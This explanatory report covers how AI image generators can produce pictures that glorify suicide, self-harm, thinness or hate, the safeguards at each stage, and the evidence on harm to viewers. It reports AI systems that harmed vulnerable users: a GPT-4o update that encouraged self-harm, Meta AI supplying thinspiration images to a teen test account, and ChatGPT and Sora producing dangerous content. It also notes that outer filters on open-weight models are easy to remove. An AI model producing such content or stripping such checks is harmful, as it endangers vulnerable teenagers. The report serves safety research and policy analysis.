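# AI-generated images that glorify suicide or promote hate: harms, safeguards and measurement

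## How image generators work and where harmful pictures can be stopped

An image generator is an AI model that makes or edits pictures from a written request, known as a prompt, and sometimes from an input picture. Such models reached the general public in 2022 and are now built into chat assistants such as ChatGPT, where people use them for illustrations, advertisements, jokes and homework. They can also produce pictures that glorify suicide or self-harm by presenting it as admirable, beautiful, a solution or something to imitate. They can produce hateful pictures too, which degrade or dehumanise people, or incite hostility to them, because of a protected trait such as ethnicity or religion. Companies try to stop these pictures at several points between the collection of training data and a user's posting of the result. The number of points depends partly on the generator's design but mostly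 on who runs it.

### From captions to pictures

An image generator learns from captioned pictures. Stable Diffusion 2.0, an early model that anyone could download, was trained on 5 billion caption-picture pairs, according to *What the DAAM* (2022). Training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, until the word "crab" reliably produces crab-like shapes, without developers writing a rule for what a crab looks like. Training also encodes whatever else the pictures captioned with a given word have in common, including things nobody wanted.

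Most image generators are diffusion models or closely related flow-matching models. *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes diffusion as a pair of opposite processes. During training, software adds random noise to a picture bit by bit until only noise remains. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and predicts the added noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and true noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and runs the process backwards.

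If one brightness value in a picture is 0.8 and the random noise for that spot is −0.4, an even mix of the two is 0.2. A flow-matching model learns to predict the change from picture to noise, which here is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Subtracting half of that change from the mix recovers the original value: 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. A new prompt has no original picture to recover. Many pictures would fit the same prompt and noise, and the model's prediction is roughly an average over them, so the software takes a small step, makes a new prediction and steps again. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *OPSD-Erase* that both families of model use this loop to generate images, even though they are trained differently.

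A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers that guide each step of image generation. The best-known encoder, CLIP, was trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and its matching text similar numbers. Because working on every pixel takes a lot of computation, most diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

Some newer generators work more like a language model. They treat a picture as a sequence of tokens, small pieces from a fixed visual vocabulary, and predict each token from all the tokens before it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts the company's earlier DALL·E, a diffusion model, with a token-by-token generator inside ChatGPT. Many systems mix the two approaches. In Qwen-Image, a model that handles both language and pictures processes the prompt, and a diffusion model draws the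 image (*Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, 2025). UniAR predicts visual tokens first, and a diffusion decoder then renders the image (*Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification*, 2026).

When an image generator is built into a chat assistant, the assistant can decline a request before any image is generated. But the generator described in OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) also uses earlier messages and uploaded pictures, so safety checks have to cover the whole conversation.

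### One request, five places to act

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the public description of a downloadable generator, includes a sample prompt for a realistic close-up photograph of a hermit crab using a soda can as its shell. The crab is on a sunlit beach, and the can is printed with the words "BFL Diffusers". Suppose a user sends this prompt to a hosted generator, which runs on a company's servers, where the company can check requests and pictures.

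**Training data.** Developers can first prevent harm when they choose which pictures the model will learn from. They commonly use classifiers, which are models that score a prompt or picture for a kind of harmful content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes using them to reduce harmful and sensitive material in the training data. Filtering is limited because generators can combine elements in new ways. The model could draw a crab in this particular can even if no photograph of that scene existed. Similarly, a picture that degrades a group may be made entirely of elements that are harmless on their own.

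**Prompt.** A language model checks each incoming request against the company's policy and refuses it if it breaks the rules. ChatGPT Images 2.5 also checks the text together with any picture the user has uploaded. The request for the crab picture passes both checks.

**Generation.** The software starts with random noise and removes it in steps, 50 of them under the sample settings. The guidance scale setting controls how closely the picture follows the words. To prevent harmful pictures at this stage, a developer can retrain the model beforehand so that it no longer draws a chosen subject, a technique called concept erasure. The software can also add a safety term to each step that pushes the picture away from harmful content. A third option is to change the request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking" mode that turns a harmful request into a safe picture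 instead of refusing it.

**Finished picture.** After the decoder produces the pixels, another check examines the picture before the user sees it. This check can catch harmful content that was not in the prompt. It must also handle any text in the picture, such as the lettering on the can.

**Sharing.** After a user downloads a picture, the company behind the generator has far less control over it. The company can attach C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of where a picture came from, and an invisible watermark such as Google DeepMind's SynthID. Both help to show that a picture came from AI, but not whether it is harmful. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes slower measures. The company watches for patterns of misuse, bans users and sends takedown requests to websites that misuse its models.

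Each check sometimes fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that developers combine several to limit the damage from any single failure, a strategy it calls defence-in-depth. Combining checks helps less when they miss the same things. Coded hate, for instance, uses symbols, allusions or jokes that outsiders may not understand. If the policy behind the prompt check does not cover a symbol, the picture check may well miss it too.

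### Who controls the checks

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and alter. Harmful pictures can in theory be stopped at the same five places, but the user controls most of them.

| Place | Hosted generator | Open-weight model on a user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The company filters it before training | The effect of filtering stays in the weights, but further training can add new material |
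| Prompt | The company checks every request | A check runs only if the user keeps it |
| Generation | The company can retrain or steer the model at any time | Changes to the weights stay until someone retrains the model; added steering is optional |
| Finished picture | The company can withhold it | A check runs only if the user keeps it |
| Sharing | The company can label pictures and close accounts | Labels are optional; websites can still remove pictures |

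The prompt and picture checks are separate programs around the generator, so they are easy to remove. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call them trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Researchers routinely disable them. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), for example, tested models with the outer filters switched off to find out what the models themselves would draw.

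A safeguard inside the weights is sturdier because it is copied along with the model file, but it is not permanent. Zheng and colleagues designed their method to withstand hostile prompts, but they excluded retraining after release from its scope because retraining can in principle bring an erased subject back.

A developer also cannot replace a faulty model that is already on thousands of private computers, or see what images people make with it. By contrast, OpenAI went back to the previous version of the GPT-4o chatbot in 2025 after outside testers found that an update encouraged self-harm, as Casper and colleagues recount.

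Open-weight models can also run with checks. A business can host one on its own servers and apply every filter in the table, which makes it a hosted generator like any other. The licence for FLUX.2 [dev] requires filters or manual review, and Black Forest Labs may contact known deployers at random to ask whether they have them. This reaches identifiable businesses but does little about private individuals running the model at home.

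Safeguards also differ in which harms they target. Black Forest Labs says it filters sexual material out of its training data and retrains its models against child sexual abuse material and fake intimate images of real people. On its hosted services, it also filters for hate and representations of self-harm. The protection it describes against images that glorify suicide or promote hate is therefore mainly in the outer layer, which a private user can remove.

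### Three routes to a harmful picture

The most obvious route to a harmful picture is a user asking for one. The harmful intent is then in the prompt, in plain or disguised words, and every check from the prompt onwards has a chance to catch it.

Image generators sometimes produce harmful pictures that the user didn't ask for. An innocent request can produce a degrading stereotype, and a request for a sad scene can produce a picture of self-harm. *SPQR* (2025) traces this to biases in the training data and to the way the text encoder arranges words. If a harmless word often appeared beside harmful pictures, the encoder's numerical representation of that word can steer the generator toward similar pictures. In a milder version, the user asks for something unpleasant and the model adds a racial pattern. Schneider and Hagendorff (2024), in *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, requested scenes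 of gang violence without mentioning race, and most of the models they tested drew Black people disproportionately often. A prompt check can't catch this because the prompt contains nothing about race. Checking the finished picture is also difficult, because each picture may look unremarkable and the bias appears only across hundreds of them. The fix has to be made in the training data or the model's weights.

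In the remaining route, the user starts from a harmless picture and edits it or adds a caption. Some of this editing happens inside the generator. *Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes tools that put the subject of an existing picture into a new setting or combine it with other objects. A hosted generator can check the uploaded picture and the instruction together. But adding a caption doesn't require AI. Anyone can download the picture of the hermit crab and type an insult across the sand in ordinary editing software, and then only the website where the picture appears can do anything about it.

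Captions are also hard to police because the picture and the words in a hateful meme may each be neutral or even funny alone, as *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020) notes. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) built a test around this problem in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*. They added harmless look-alikes to their memes so that a classifier that relied on only the picture or only the text would struggle. For *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026), researchers made harmless counterparts of harmful generated pictures by replacing the words on them with a positive phrase.

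### Recall, precision and AUC-ROC

Classifiers do much of the checking, and an invented example shows how researchers grade them. A classifier scores ten pictures from 0 to 100. The four harmful pictures score 90, 80, 60 and 30, and the six harmless ones score 70, 55, 40, 20, 10 and 5. If the company blocks everything above 50, it blocks five pictures, three of them harmful.

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches, here three out of four, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here three out of five, or 60%. Moving the cut-off usually improves one and worsens the other. With a cut-off of 25, the classifier catches all four harmful pictures but also blocks three harmless ones, so precision falls to 57%. With a cut-off of 75, it blocks no harmless pictures but misses half of the harmful ones.

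AUC-ROC measures the quality of the scores without requiring a cut-off. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags. It also equals the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, which is how Google explains it in its training material for developers. The ten pictures make 24 such pairs. The harmful pictures with scores of 90 and 80 each score higher than all six harmless ones, the 60 scores higher than five and the 30 higher than three. The harmful picture therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUC-ROC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

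All three numbers depend on which pictures someone has judged harmful, and precision also depends heavily on how rare those pictures are. If the six harmless pictures were replaced with 6,000 whose scores had the same spread, recall would still be 75% and AUC-ROC would still be 0.83. But the classifier would block 2,000 harmless pictures along with the three harmful ones, and precision would fall to about 0.15%. A live service is much closer to this second case, because nearly all requests are innocent. Blocks on legitimate requests are called over-refusals, and the 2,000 pictures blocked by mistake would include some suicide-prevention posters or illustrations for a history lesson.

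## What counts as glorifying suicide or self-harm

A picture glorifies suicide or self-harm if it presents the act as admirable, beautiful, a solution to suffering or something to imitate. Any one of these is enough, and the picture doesn't have to show the act. For example, a photograph of flowers on a grave glorifies suicide if the caption praises the dead person's decision to die. A company needs a definition like this because it can't tell a suicide-prevention poster from a picture that glorifies suicide just by looking at the subject. Both may show a young man alone in a dark room.

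Much of what people post or draw about suicide falls outside this definition, although some of it is dangerous for other reasons.

| Kind of content | What it does | How it relates to glorification |
|---|---|---|
| Depiction | Shows a death, an injury or the aftermath | Not glorification unless the picture or its caption adds approval |
| Instruction | Explains how to carry out the act | Dangerous even in a disapproving tone |
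| Encouragement | Urges someone to do it | Often glorifies, but can also work through insults or pressure |
| Expression of distress | Shows how its maker feels | Glorifies if death appears as a welcome relief |
| Recovery story | Tells how someone survived or stopped | Treats survival as the good outcome, but may include details that harm others |
| News | Reports a real event | Can glorify by turning the dead person into a hero |
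| Art | Explores the subject, sometimes beautifully | Depends heavily on setting and period |
| Prevention material | Points people towards help | May show despair, but not as something to want |

Campaigners who test AI products also distinguish instruction from approval. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a 2025 test of ChatGPT's written answers. The test's criteria covered answers that gave instructions, encouragement or enabling information, and separately those that presented the behaviour "in a positive or normalizing way". Normalising is broader than glorifying, because a joke can make self-harm seem ordinary without making it seem beautiful.

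### How companies and regulators word it

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 defines suicide content that is harmful to children as content that "encourages, promotes or provides instructions for suicide", with parallel wording for self-injury and eating disorders. The definition doesn't use the word "glorify", so the Act covers a beautiful picture of a death only if it counts as promotion. *Protecting Children from Harms Online* (2025), by the communications regulator Ofcom, tells websites to consider an image's context as well as the image. Hashtags, emojis, a song, the comments or the group where an image was posted can all show that it promotes suicide, even if it seems harmless.

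Meta's *Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders* policy for Facebook and Instagram is wider. It bars people from celebrating or promoting these things "intentionally or unintentionally", and it covers fictional material such as memes and illustrations. Like the rest of Meta's *Community Standards*, it also applies to AI-generated content. The policy bans much that isn't glorification, including graphic self-injury in any context, mockery of victims and pictures of a person who attempted or died by suicide. Counts of posts removed under it therefore can't be used as counts of glorifying pictures.

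Companies that run generators have published shorter rules. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, written for the company's video generator, describes checks on prompts and finished videos that try to block "self-harm promotion". That phrase plainly covers a video urging viewers to hurt themselves, but it is less clear whether it covers a beautiful, wordless scene of a death. In 2023 the image company Midjourney asked users only to avoid "visually shocking or disturbing content", which fits this harm poorly because a glorifying picture may be neither shocking nor disturbing. Snapchat's rules at the time named "glorification of self-harm". The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2023) quoted the Midjourney and Snapchat rules in a report on how chatbots and image generators respond to requests about eating disorders.

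Suicide-prevention specialists pay particular attention to how a post affects other people who see it. They worry about glamorous portrayals, jokes, tips on hiding injuries, and posts that distress someone by accident. They also want to protect the help people find online. Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, told Ofcom that regulation should reduce harm "while preserving the valuable support and connection" available to people who are suicidal or self-harming. The charity did not support Ofcom's codes on illegal content because it thought they lacked this nuance.

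### Hard cases

A romanticised picture of a death is the easiest of the hard cases to judge. If a generator draws a dead teenager as a peaceful figure in golden light, surrounded by flowers, the composition presents the death as beautiful, so the picture alone is enough to count as glorification. A caption calling it a tribute or fiction wouldn't change that, and Meta's policy would bar the picture with either caption. A classifier trained to look for blood and wounds could still miss it.

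A photograph of healed scars reveals little by itself about whether the person posting it approves of self-harm. The same photograph might accompany a recovery story about two good years or a message about missing self-harm, which may promote it. Meta allows the photograph in a recovery post, but adds a warning screen and hides it from users under 18. The rules for advertisers in Meta's *Suicide, Self-Injury, and Eating Disorders* forbid showing healed cuts even in a recovery context.

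A recovery post can be harmful even when its author means well. According to Facebook's *Partnering with Experts to Protect People from Self-Harm and Suicide* (2019), specialists told the company that some graphic images of self-harm can unintentionally promote it, even when the person is describing a recovery. Facebook then banned graphic images of cutting in every context. The specialists still wanted people to be free to admit to self-harm, because doing so often connects them with support. Ofcom warns that a recovery post may meet the legal definition of harmful content even if its author means no harm. Comments can make a post more harmful if other users describe methods or encourage imitation.

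Removing too much content also hurts people. *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman's 2025 study of generative AI and eating disorders, reviews earlier social media research in which people whose recovery-related posts had disappeared described losing community and autonomy and feeling erased. Software also has trouble telling recovery content from harmful content. STV News' *Search engines can be one-click gateways to harmful content, Ofcom warns* reports the regulator's observation that pictures glorifying self-harm are hard to tell from those shared for medical or recovery purposes. An image generator has even less context than a social network because the picture hasn't been posted yet, so there are no comments, hashtags or followers to examine.

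The definition could cover paintings of historical suicides if people applied it literally. Henry Wallis's *Chatterton* (1856) shows the poet Thomas Chatterton, who died at 17 in 1770, lying in soft light beneath an attic window. Because the painting makes his death look beautiful, it arguably glorifies suicide under the definition's wording. Meta's ban on depictions of a person who died by suicide has no stated exception for art, though its *Community Standards* let the company keep otherwise forbidden content that is newsworthy and in the public interest. On a museum's website, with the artist, the date and the story of the poet's life, the painting informs people about the past, but the same reproduction would promote suicide in a feed of posts recommending death to unhappy teenagers. A newly generated image that treated a recent death the same way would be much harder to defend because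 it would lack the painting's historical distance.

A distressed user may ask a generator for a bleak picture, such as a small figure walking away down a grey street. This expresses a feeling without glorifying suicide or self-harm. But if the user asks for a picture in which death brings peace, the result presents death as a solution and so meets the definition, even if the user is sincere. The user's intent matters more in deciding how to respond than in deciding whether the picture glorifies suicide. Meta doesn't automatically remove imagery that presents death as an escape. It offers the person sources of support and limits the post to adults. That seems more sensible than treating someone in distress as an ordinary rule-breaker. A hosted generator could do something similar by declining the picture and offering help, since a refusal alone would give the person no support.

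### Pictures of extreme thinness

Images that idealise extreme thinness, known as "thinspiration" or "thinspo", are the least settled case. Winecoff and Klyman define the AI-generated kind as content that inspires or pressures people to conform to idealised body standards, often through aggressive weight loss. These images usually show a body rather than a harmful act, but they may still present the result of starvation as beautiful and worth imitating.

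Rule-makers disagree about whether eating disorder content belongs under self-harm. The UK Act lists eating disorders separately. Many lists of AI risks put them under self-harm, which Winecoff and Klyman criticise because a combined score may not show how well a safeguard handles eating disorders. Their example is an early safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry and research consortium. It included eating disorders but counted only content that enabled, encouraged or endorsed intentional self-harm, excluding dieting advice and negative body image. An image test with the same rule could miss most thinspiration.

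The rules also differ on whether an image alone can break them. The *Self Harm* policy of BandLab, a music-making platform, bans the "glorification of thinness", so a moderator could act on an image without any text. Meta removes pictures that focus on features such as visible ribs only when they appear with terms associated with eating disorders. In a recovery context, it puts them behind a warning screen. Meta's approach protects thin people, patients and medical illustrators from having ordinary pictures removed, but a harmful picture can get through if it has no caption or its caption uses unfamiliar slang.

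In January 2024, Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* tested how Meta handled pictures combined with text. The researchers used Meta's own image generator to make a picture of a sad, very thin young woman beside a scale, added text that recommended pro-anorexia Instagram accounts, and submitted the result as a Facebook advertisement for 13- to 17-year-olds. Facebook approved it within minutes, and the researchers cancelled it before anyone saw it. The picture might have suited an article about anorexia, but the text made it promotion. Facebook had rejected an earlier version with a different generated picture of a woman, on the grounds that it seemed to encourage negative self-perception. So Meta's review did respond to the picture, but it approved text that openly promoted an eating disorder.

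Whether a picture of a body is harmful can depend on who sees it. One of Winecoff and Klyman's interviewees, the psychologist Ashley Moskovich, said that some people with eating disorders use pictures of larger bodies as "reverse triggers", examples of what they fear becoming. No classifier could identify such a picture as harmful from its pixels. Winecoff and Klyman also explain that, unlike with magazine photographs and social media posts, a user can ask a generator for an idealised figure with their own height, hair colour, age and ethnicity, then ask for thinner versions as their goal weight falls. The interviewees considered this especially dangerous because a body that looks familiar may seem attainable. These are informed predictions from clinicians and other specialists. The study didn't measure how often patients make such pictures or what happens to the patients afterwards.

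### The 2023 test of image generators

The best-known test of image generators in this area is about eating disorders. In the summer of 2023, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate gave the same 20 prompts to three generators: OpenAI's DALL-E, Midjourney and Stability AI's DreamStudio. The researchers judged 19 of the 60 resulting sets of images (32%) harmful because they glorified unrealistic body standards.

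| Generator | Harmful sets out of 20 |
|---|---|
| DALL-E | 2 |
| Midjourney | 6 |
| DreamStudio | 11 |

Only three of the 19 harmful results came with a warning. The 32% figure covers only pictures. The group's headline figure, 41% of 180 prompts, also includes 120 chatbot answers, half of which came from prompts designed to defeat the chatbots' safety features.

The test showed that these services would draw emaciated bodies for users who openly asked for them. Some of the prompts named anorexia, and others used slang from pro-eating-disorder communities. A few could have come from an ordinary fitness or fashion website, and it is debatable whether a generator should refuse those. The test did not measure how often people received such pictures without asking for them, or what share of all requests produced them.

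Twenty prompts per generator is also a small sample. If they had been a random selection of similar requests, Midjourney's 6 out of 20 would be consistent with a true rate between about 15% and 52%. Chance could explain the gap between DALL-E and Midjourney, but not the wider gap between DALL-E and DreamStudio. The campaign group judged the images itself and published no detailed scoring rules. It understandably withheld some images because they were distressing, but this makes its verdicts harder for outsiders to check. All three companies' models have changed a great deal since then, so the figures are out of date.

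The same investigation found evidence that people were already using generators this way. On an eating-disorder forum with more than 500,000 users, members had opened a thread for AI-generated thinspiration, where they posted pictures and recommended DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. One member planned to make many personalised pictures once the software could draw good faces, which current generators can do. The investigators didn't report how many members took part.

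### What later tests have found

Later reports of generated pictures are mostly single cases. In The Washington Post's *Instagram's chatbot helped teen accounts plan suicide* (2025), a columnist reported that Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram and Facebook, supplied thinspiration images of gaunt women when she tested it. The assistant's stored notes on the test account said that the user weighed 81 pounds, was in ninth grade and wanted inspiration to eat less. Meta replied that it doesn't permit content encouraging suicide or eating disorders and was working on the problems. The column shows that a major hosted generator could still produce such pictures two years after the 2023 test, but one reporter's experience can't show how often.

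One case involving video is weaker evidence of glorification than it sounds. Ekō's *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) reports that the campaign group's researchers used teenage accounts to make 22 harmful videos, including some "explicitly suggesting self-harm". OpenAI's safety document, *Sora 2*, acknowledges that the model may produce self-harm content without added safeguards. Futurism's *OpenAI's Sora Is Letting Teens Generate Videos of School Shootings* describes one of Ekō's examples, in which a girl takes drugs with a pistol beside her. Ekō said this suggested a risk of self-harm. It is disturbing that a 13-year-old's account could produce this, but nothing in the description suggests that the video presented self-harm as attractive. Ekō also did not report the total number of attempts, so we cannot calculate a failure rate.

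Larger tests of image generators include self-harm prompts, but a harmful image doesn't necessarily glorify suicide or self-harm. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, such prompts led to unsafe content in 34.5% of cases, mostly because the images were graphically violent. Such images may deserve blocking, but showing graphic violence is different from making death look peaceful.

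Very few generated pictures that glorify suicide or self-harm have been publicly documented, and the clearest cases concern thinness. Harmful chatbot text is much better documented. In *Fake Friend*, its 2025 test of ChatGPT, the Center for Countering Digital Hate classified more than half of 1,200 written responses as dangerous (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*). The Center's 2023 image test had 60 results and no prompts about suicide.

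Reviews of products that produce both text and pictures have found the self-harm problems in the text. Common Sense Media's *Meta AI*, a risk assessment by an American group that rates media for families, describes alarming conversations about suicide. Its findings about pictures concern sexualised "selfies" from AI characters and ethnic stereotypes. In Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026), the self-harm findings also come from conversations, and the main finding about pictures is sexual deepfakes. Neither review is evidence of whether the products' image generators glorify self-harm, since a chatbot's answers and a generator's pictures can go through different checks.

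Studies of social media can't fill this gap because they count harmful posts whether or not AI made them. In 2025 the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity, set up accounts posing as a 15-year-old girl who had already engaged with posts about suicide, self-harm and depression (Galvin, *TikTok and Instagram accused of pushing suicide-related content to teens*, 2025). The charity reviewed 300 Instagram Reels and 242 TikTok videos and judged 97% and 96% of the recommended videos harmful, respectively, according to CARE's *Tik Tok and Instagram accused of targeting children* (2025). Those percentages describe what the apps recommend to an account with this history, not what an average teenager sees.

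A survey gives a better idea of ordinary exposure. The Molly Rose Foundation (2026) found in April and May 2026 that over a third of 13- to 17-year-olds were still encountering high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders. The share had been similar a year earlier, before the Online Safety Act's child-protection codes took effect. Neither the recommendation test nor the survey counted AI-generated pictures, so it is unknown how much image generators contribute to this exposure.

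## Whether images of self-harm damage mental health

The argument that image generators damage mental health by glorifying suicide or self-harm has four premises:

1. Vulnerable people see images of self-harm or suicide.
2. Seeing them worsens distress or behaviour in some of those people.
3. Generated images affect viewers as photographs and drawings made by people do.
4. Generators add exposure that would not otherwise happen.

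Surveys leave little doubt that vulnerable people see images of self-harm, and there is fairly good evidence that viewing them worsens some people's mental health. Claims about AI-generated images have much weaker support, because most of the research concerns photographs and posts that people made themselves, and much of it predates public image generators, which arrived in 2022.

### Who sees these images

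In early 2025, 34.5% of 28,797 pupils aged 11 to 18 in England said they had come across content about self-harm online in the past month (Bear, Soneson and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content*). The share was 24% among boys, 42% among girls and 63% among trans and gender-diverse pupils. Just over half of the exposed pupils had seen such content only once or twice. Two-thirds said it had appeared in their feed or as a suggestion, and only 7.5% had searched for it.

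The pupils who had seen this content were lonelier, more anxious and more depressed than those who had not. The link with depression was strongest among pupils who had found the content only by searching. But the question covered supportive posts and text as well as pictures, and the 49 schools and colleges were mainly in Liverpool and Oxfordshire, so the figures don't give a national rate of exposure to harmful images.

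An older American survey asked specifically about Instagram. For *Effects of exposure to self-harm on social media* (2019), Florian Arendt, Sebastian Scherr and Dan Romer questioned 729 adults aged 18 to 29 in May and June 2018. At the first interview, 43% had seen a post showing self-harm, and 80% of those had come across it by accident, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Self-harm Images on Instagram Associated with Subsequent Self-harm in Viewers*. The true share of young adults who had seen such a post may be lower than 43%, because the researchers recruited through gaming websites and told people that the survey was partly about suicide, which may have attracted those already concerned about it.

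Marchant, Lewis and colleagues surveyed 5,294 people, 95% of whom had a history of self-harm, for *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* (2026). About 86% had first seen self-harm content on social media by age 14, and 17% by age 10.

### What viewers report

Two systematic reviews cover research on viewing self-harm images online. *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs* (Marchant, Hawton and colleagues, 2021) covers 19 studies of young people, found in a search that ended in February 2019. Some viewers felt an urge to hurt themselves, or felt they had failed because their own injuries were less severe. Others felt calmer or less alone. Only three of the studies included direct questions about how viewing or sharing such images had affected people, and they had 90 participants in total.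 The others were analyses of posts and comments or tests of prevention videos.

Susi, Glover-Ford and colleagues (2023), in *Research Review*, found 15 studies up to January 2022. All 15 reported harmful effects, including stronger urges and more severe self-harm. Nine also reported protective effects, such as support from other users or a feeling of relief that replaced the urge. These counts don't show how harm compares with protection overall, because they don't measure how many viewers were harmed or how badly. In one Canadian study, 52% of 89 message-board posts described photographs of self-injury as unhelpful and 45% as helpful. The two reviews share at least five studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

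The effect seems to vary within the same person too. In the 2026 survey by Marchant and colleagues, 35% of respondents said seeing or sharing self-harm content worsened their mood, only 1.5% said it improved their mood, and 53% said the effect depended on how they felt at the time. About three-quarters of those with a history of self-harm said they had hurt themselves more severely as a result of what they saw. But respondents were volunteers, many of them from a register for self-harm research, and they had to judge what they would have done if they had never seen the content, which is hard to know.

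### Did the images cause the harm?

People who already self-harm have reasons to look for these images. *The Journey of Engaging With Web-Based Self-Harm and Suicide Content* lists several motives, including peer support, help in a crisis and keeping a record of recovery. For *The influence of online images on self-harm*, Jacob, Evans and Scourfield (2017) interviewed 21 young people in Wales who had self-harmed. They went online about self-harm mainly for images, more than for conversation. Some looked at pictures to get into the mood to self-harm. In the Australian survey *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?*, the odds of having searched for such content were about seven times as high among young people with experience of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or suicide as among other young people.

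An invented example shows how this could mislead researchers. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young adults are at high risk. In a given month, 40% of them and 5% of the other 800 hurt themselves, whether or not they see self-harm images. Suppose also that 60% of the high-risk group see the images, compared with 20% of the rest. Of the 280 people who see the images, 56 would hurt themselves (20%), compared with 64 of the 720 who don't (9%). Viewers would have more than twice the rate of self-harm even though the images had no effect.

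A person in distress could see more self-harm content without searching for it, because a feed may show more of it to someone who lingers on sad posts. Counting only accidental viewing therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of the images from the effect of existing distress.

Researchers can instead compare people with the same level of risk. In the example, 40% of high-risk people hurt themselves whether or not they saw the images, so the false effect disappears. Arendt, Scherr and Romer tried to do this by interviewing the same people twice, a month apart. People who had seen self-harm on Instagram by the first interview were more likely to report harming themselves at the second, even after the researchers controlled for earlier self-harm. They also had more suicidal thoughts. This is better evidence than a single survey because the exposure came before the outcome. But the researchers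 couldn't measure every part of a person's risk. A personal crisis, for example, could have led someone both to look for the images and, later, to hurt themselves.

At the first interview, a third of those who had seen the posts, about 100 people, said they had copied what they saw. It is hard to dismiss all of their accounts, though some of these people might have hurt themselves in another way if they had never seen the posts.

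*Trajectories of Persistent Exposure to Self-Harm–Encouraging Websites and Subsequent Mental Health Outcomes* (Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and Banyard, 2026) followed 2,197 Americans aged 13 to 22 for a year. The study asked about websites that encourage suicide, self-injury or disordered eating, not about images in particular. The analysis of each outcome included only people who didn't report it at the start, and adjusted for depression, anxiety and other differences. Among people who reported seeing such sites at both interviews, the estimated chance of recent self-injury at the end was 25.7%, compared with 10.2% among those who reported seeing none. For suicidal thoughts, the figures were 33.4% and 21.3%.

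These results don't establish whether exposure came before self-injury. The final interview asked about websites seen in the past year and self-injury in the past two weeks, so a participant could have started self-injuring before visiting the sites. People who reported exposure only at the first interview, and so had clearly seen the sites before the outcome, showed no significant increase in any of the three outcomes, but there were only 176 of them, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Participants also counted as free of self-injury at the start if they had not self-injured in the previous two weeks, even if they had done so a month earlier.

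Experiments deal with selection better because the researcher decides what people see. One experiment in the review by Susi and colleagues found that self-harm images lowered viewers' mood more than words did, particularly among women. In *The influence of peer non-suicidal self-harm on young adults' urges to self-harm*, 97 young adults read short accounts of a peer's self-harm. They then rated their ability to control urges to self-harm lower than they had at the start, by an average of 0.74 points if the peer was someone to admire and 0.47 if the peer was neutral. Each participant served as their own comparison, so long-standing differences between people can't explain the drop. But the experiment measured feelings over a short session, and people who feel less in control don't necessarily hurt themselves. Ethics committees are unlikely to approve an experiment that shows glorifying images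 to suicidal teenagers for months, so evidence on long-term effects will probably always come from weaker designs.

These images probably harm some viewers, especially people who already self-harm and see them repeatedly. The evidence isn't enough to estimate how many people they harm, or the average effect on a teenager who sees one picture in a feed.

### Imitation and stories of coping

Suicide researchers call the imitation of suicides reported or portrayed in the media the "Werther effect", after the hero of a novel by Goethe. The opposite is the "Papageno effect", in which a story about someone who gets through a suicidal crisis protects people who hear it. It is named after a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* who abandons his plan to die when others remind him of another way out.

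Bear and colleagues consider the evidence on traditional media more established than the evidence on social media. News organisations have responded to the evidence on traditional media by limiting detail about methods and keeping suicide coverage away from their main pages. For self-harm images, the evidence of imitation is mixed. Many viewers say they have copied what they saw, but studies of timing have not found the pattern that imitation would be expected to produce. Marchant and colleagues describe a German study of Instagram in which pictures of wounds drew about twice as many comments as other pictures, which might reward people for posting them. Yet the pictures did not cluster in time, as they might if each one prompted others. The review also covers a study of emergency departments in Ontario after a teenager's video about bullying and self-harm became famous following her death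 in 2012. The study found no rise in visits by 11- to 17-year-olds for suicidal thoughts and self-harm.

Neither result rules out imitation. Someone who imitates the self-harm in a picture may never post a picture of their own, and many people who self-harm never go to hospital. An effect on a small number of vulnerable teenagers could also be too small to detect in an average for a whole province.

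In *Navigating Suicide-Related Online Content in Individuals With Lived Experience of Suicidality*, a survey of people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or behaviour, about 37% of 338 participants said that viewing suicide-related content had sometimes or often stopped them from attempting suicide, while 20% said it had contributed to an attempt. These groups may overlap. The helpful material included stories from people bereaved by suicide and links to support services. Some of the people who said content had contributed to an attempt had learned about methods from it.

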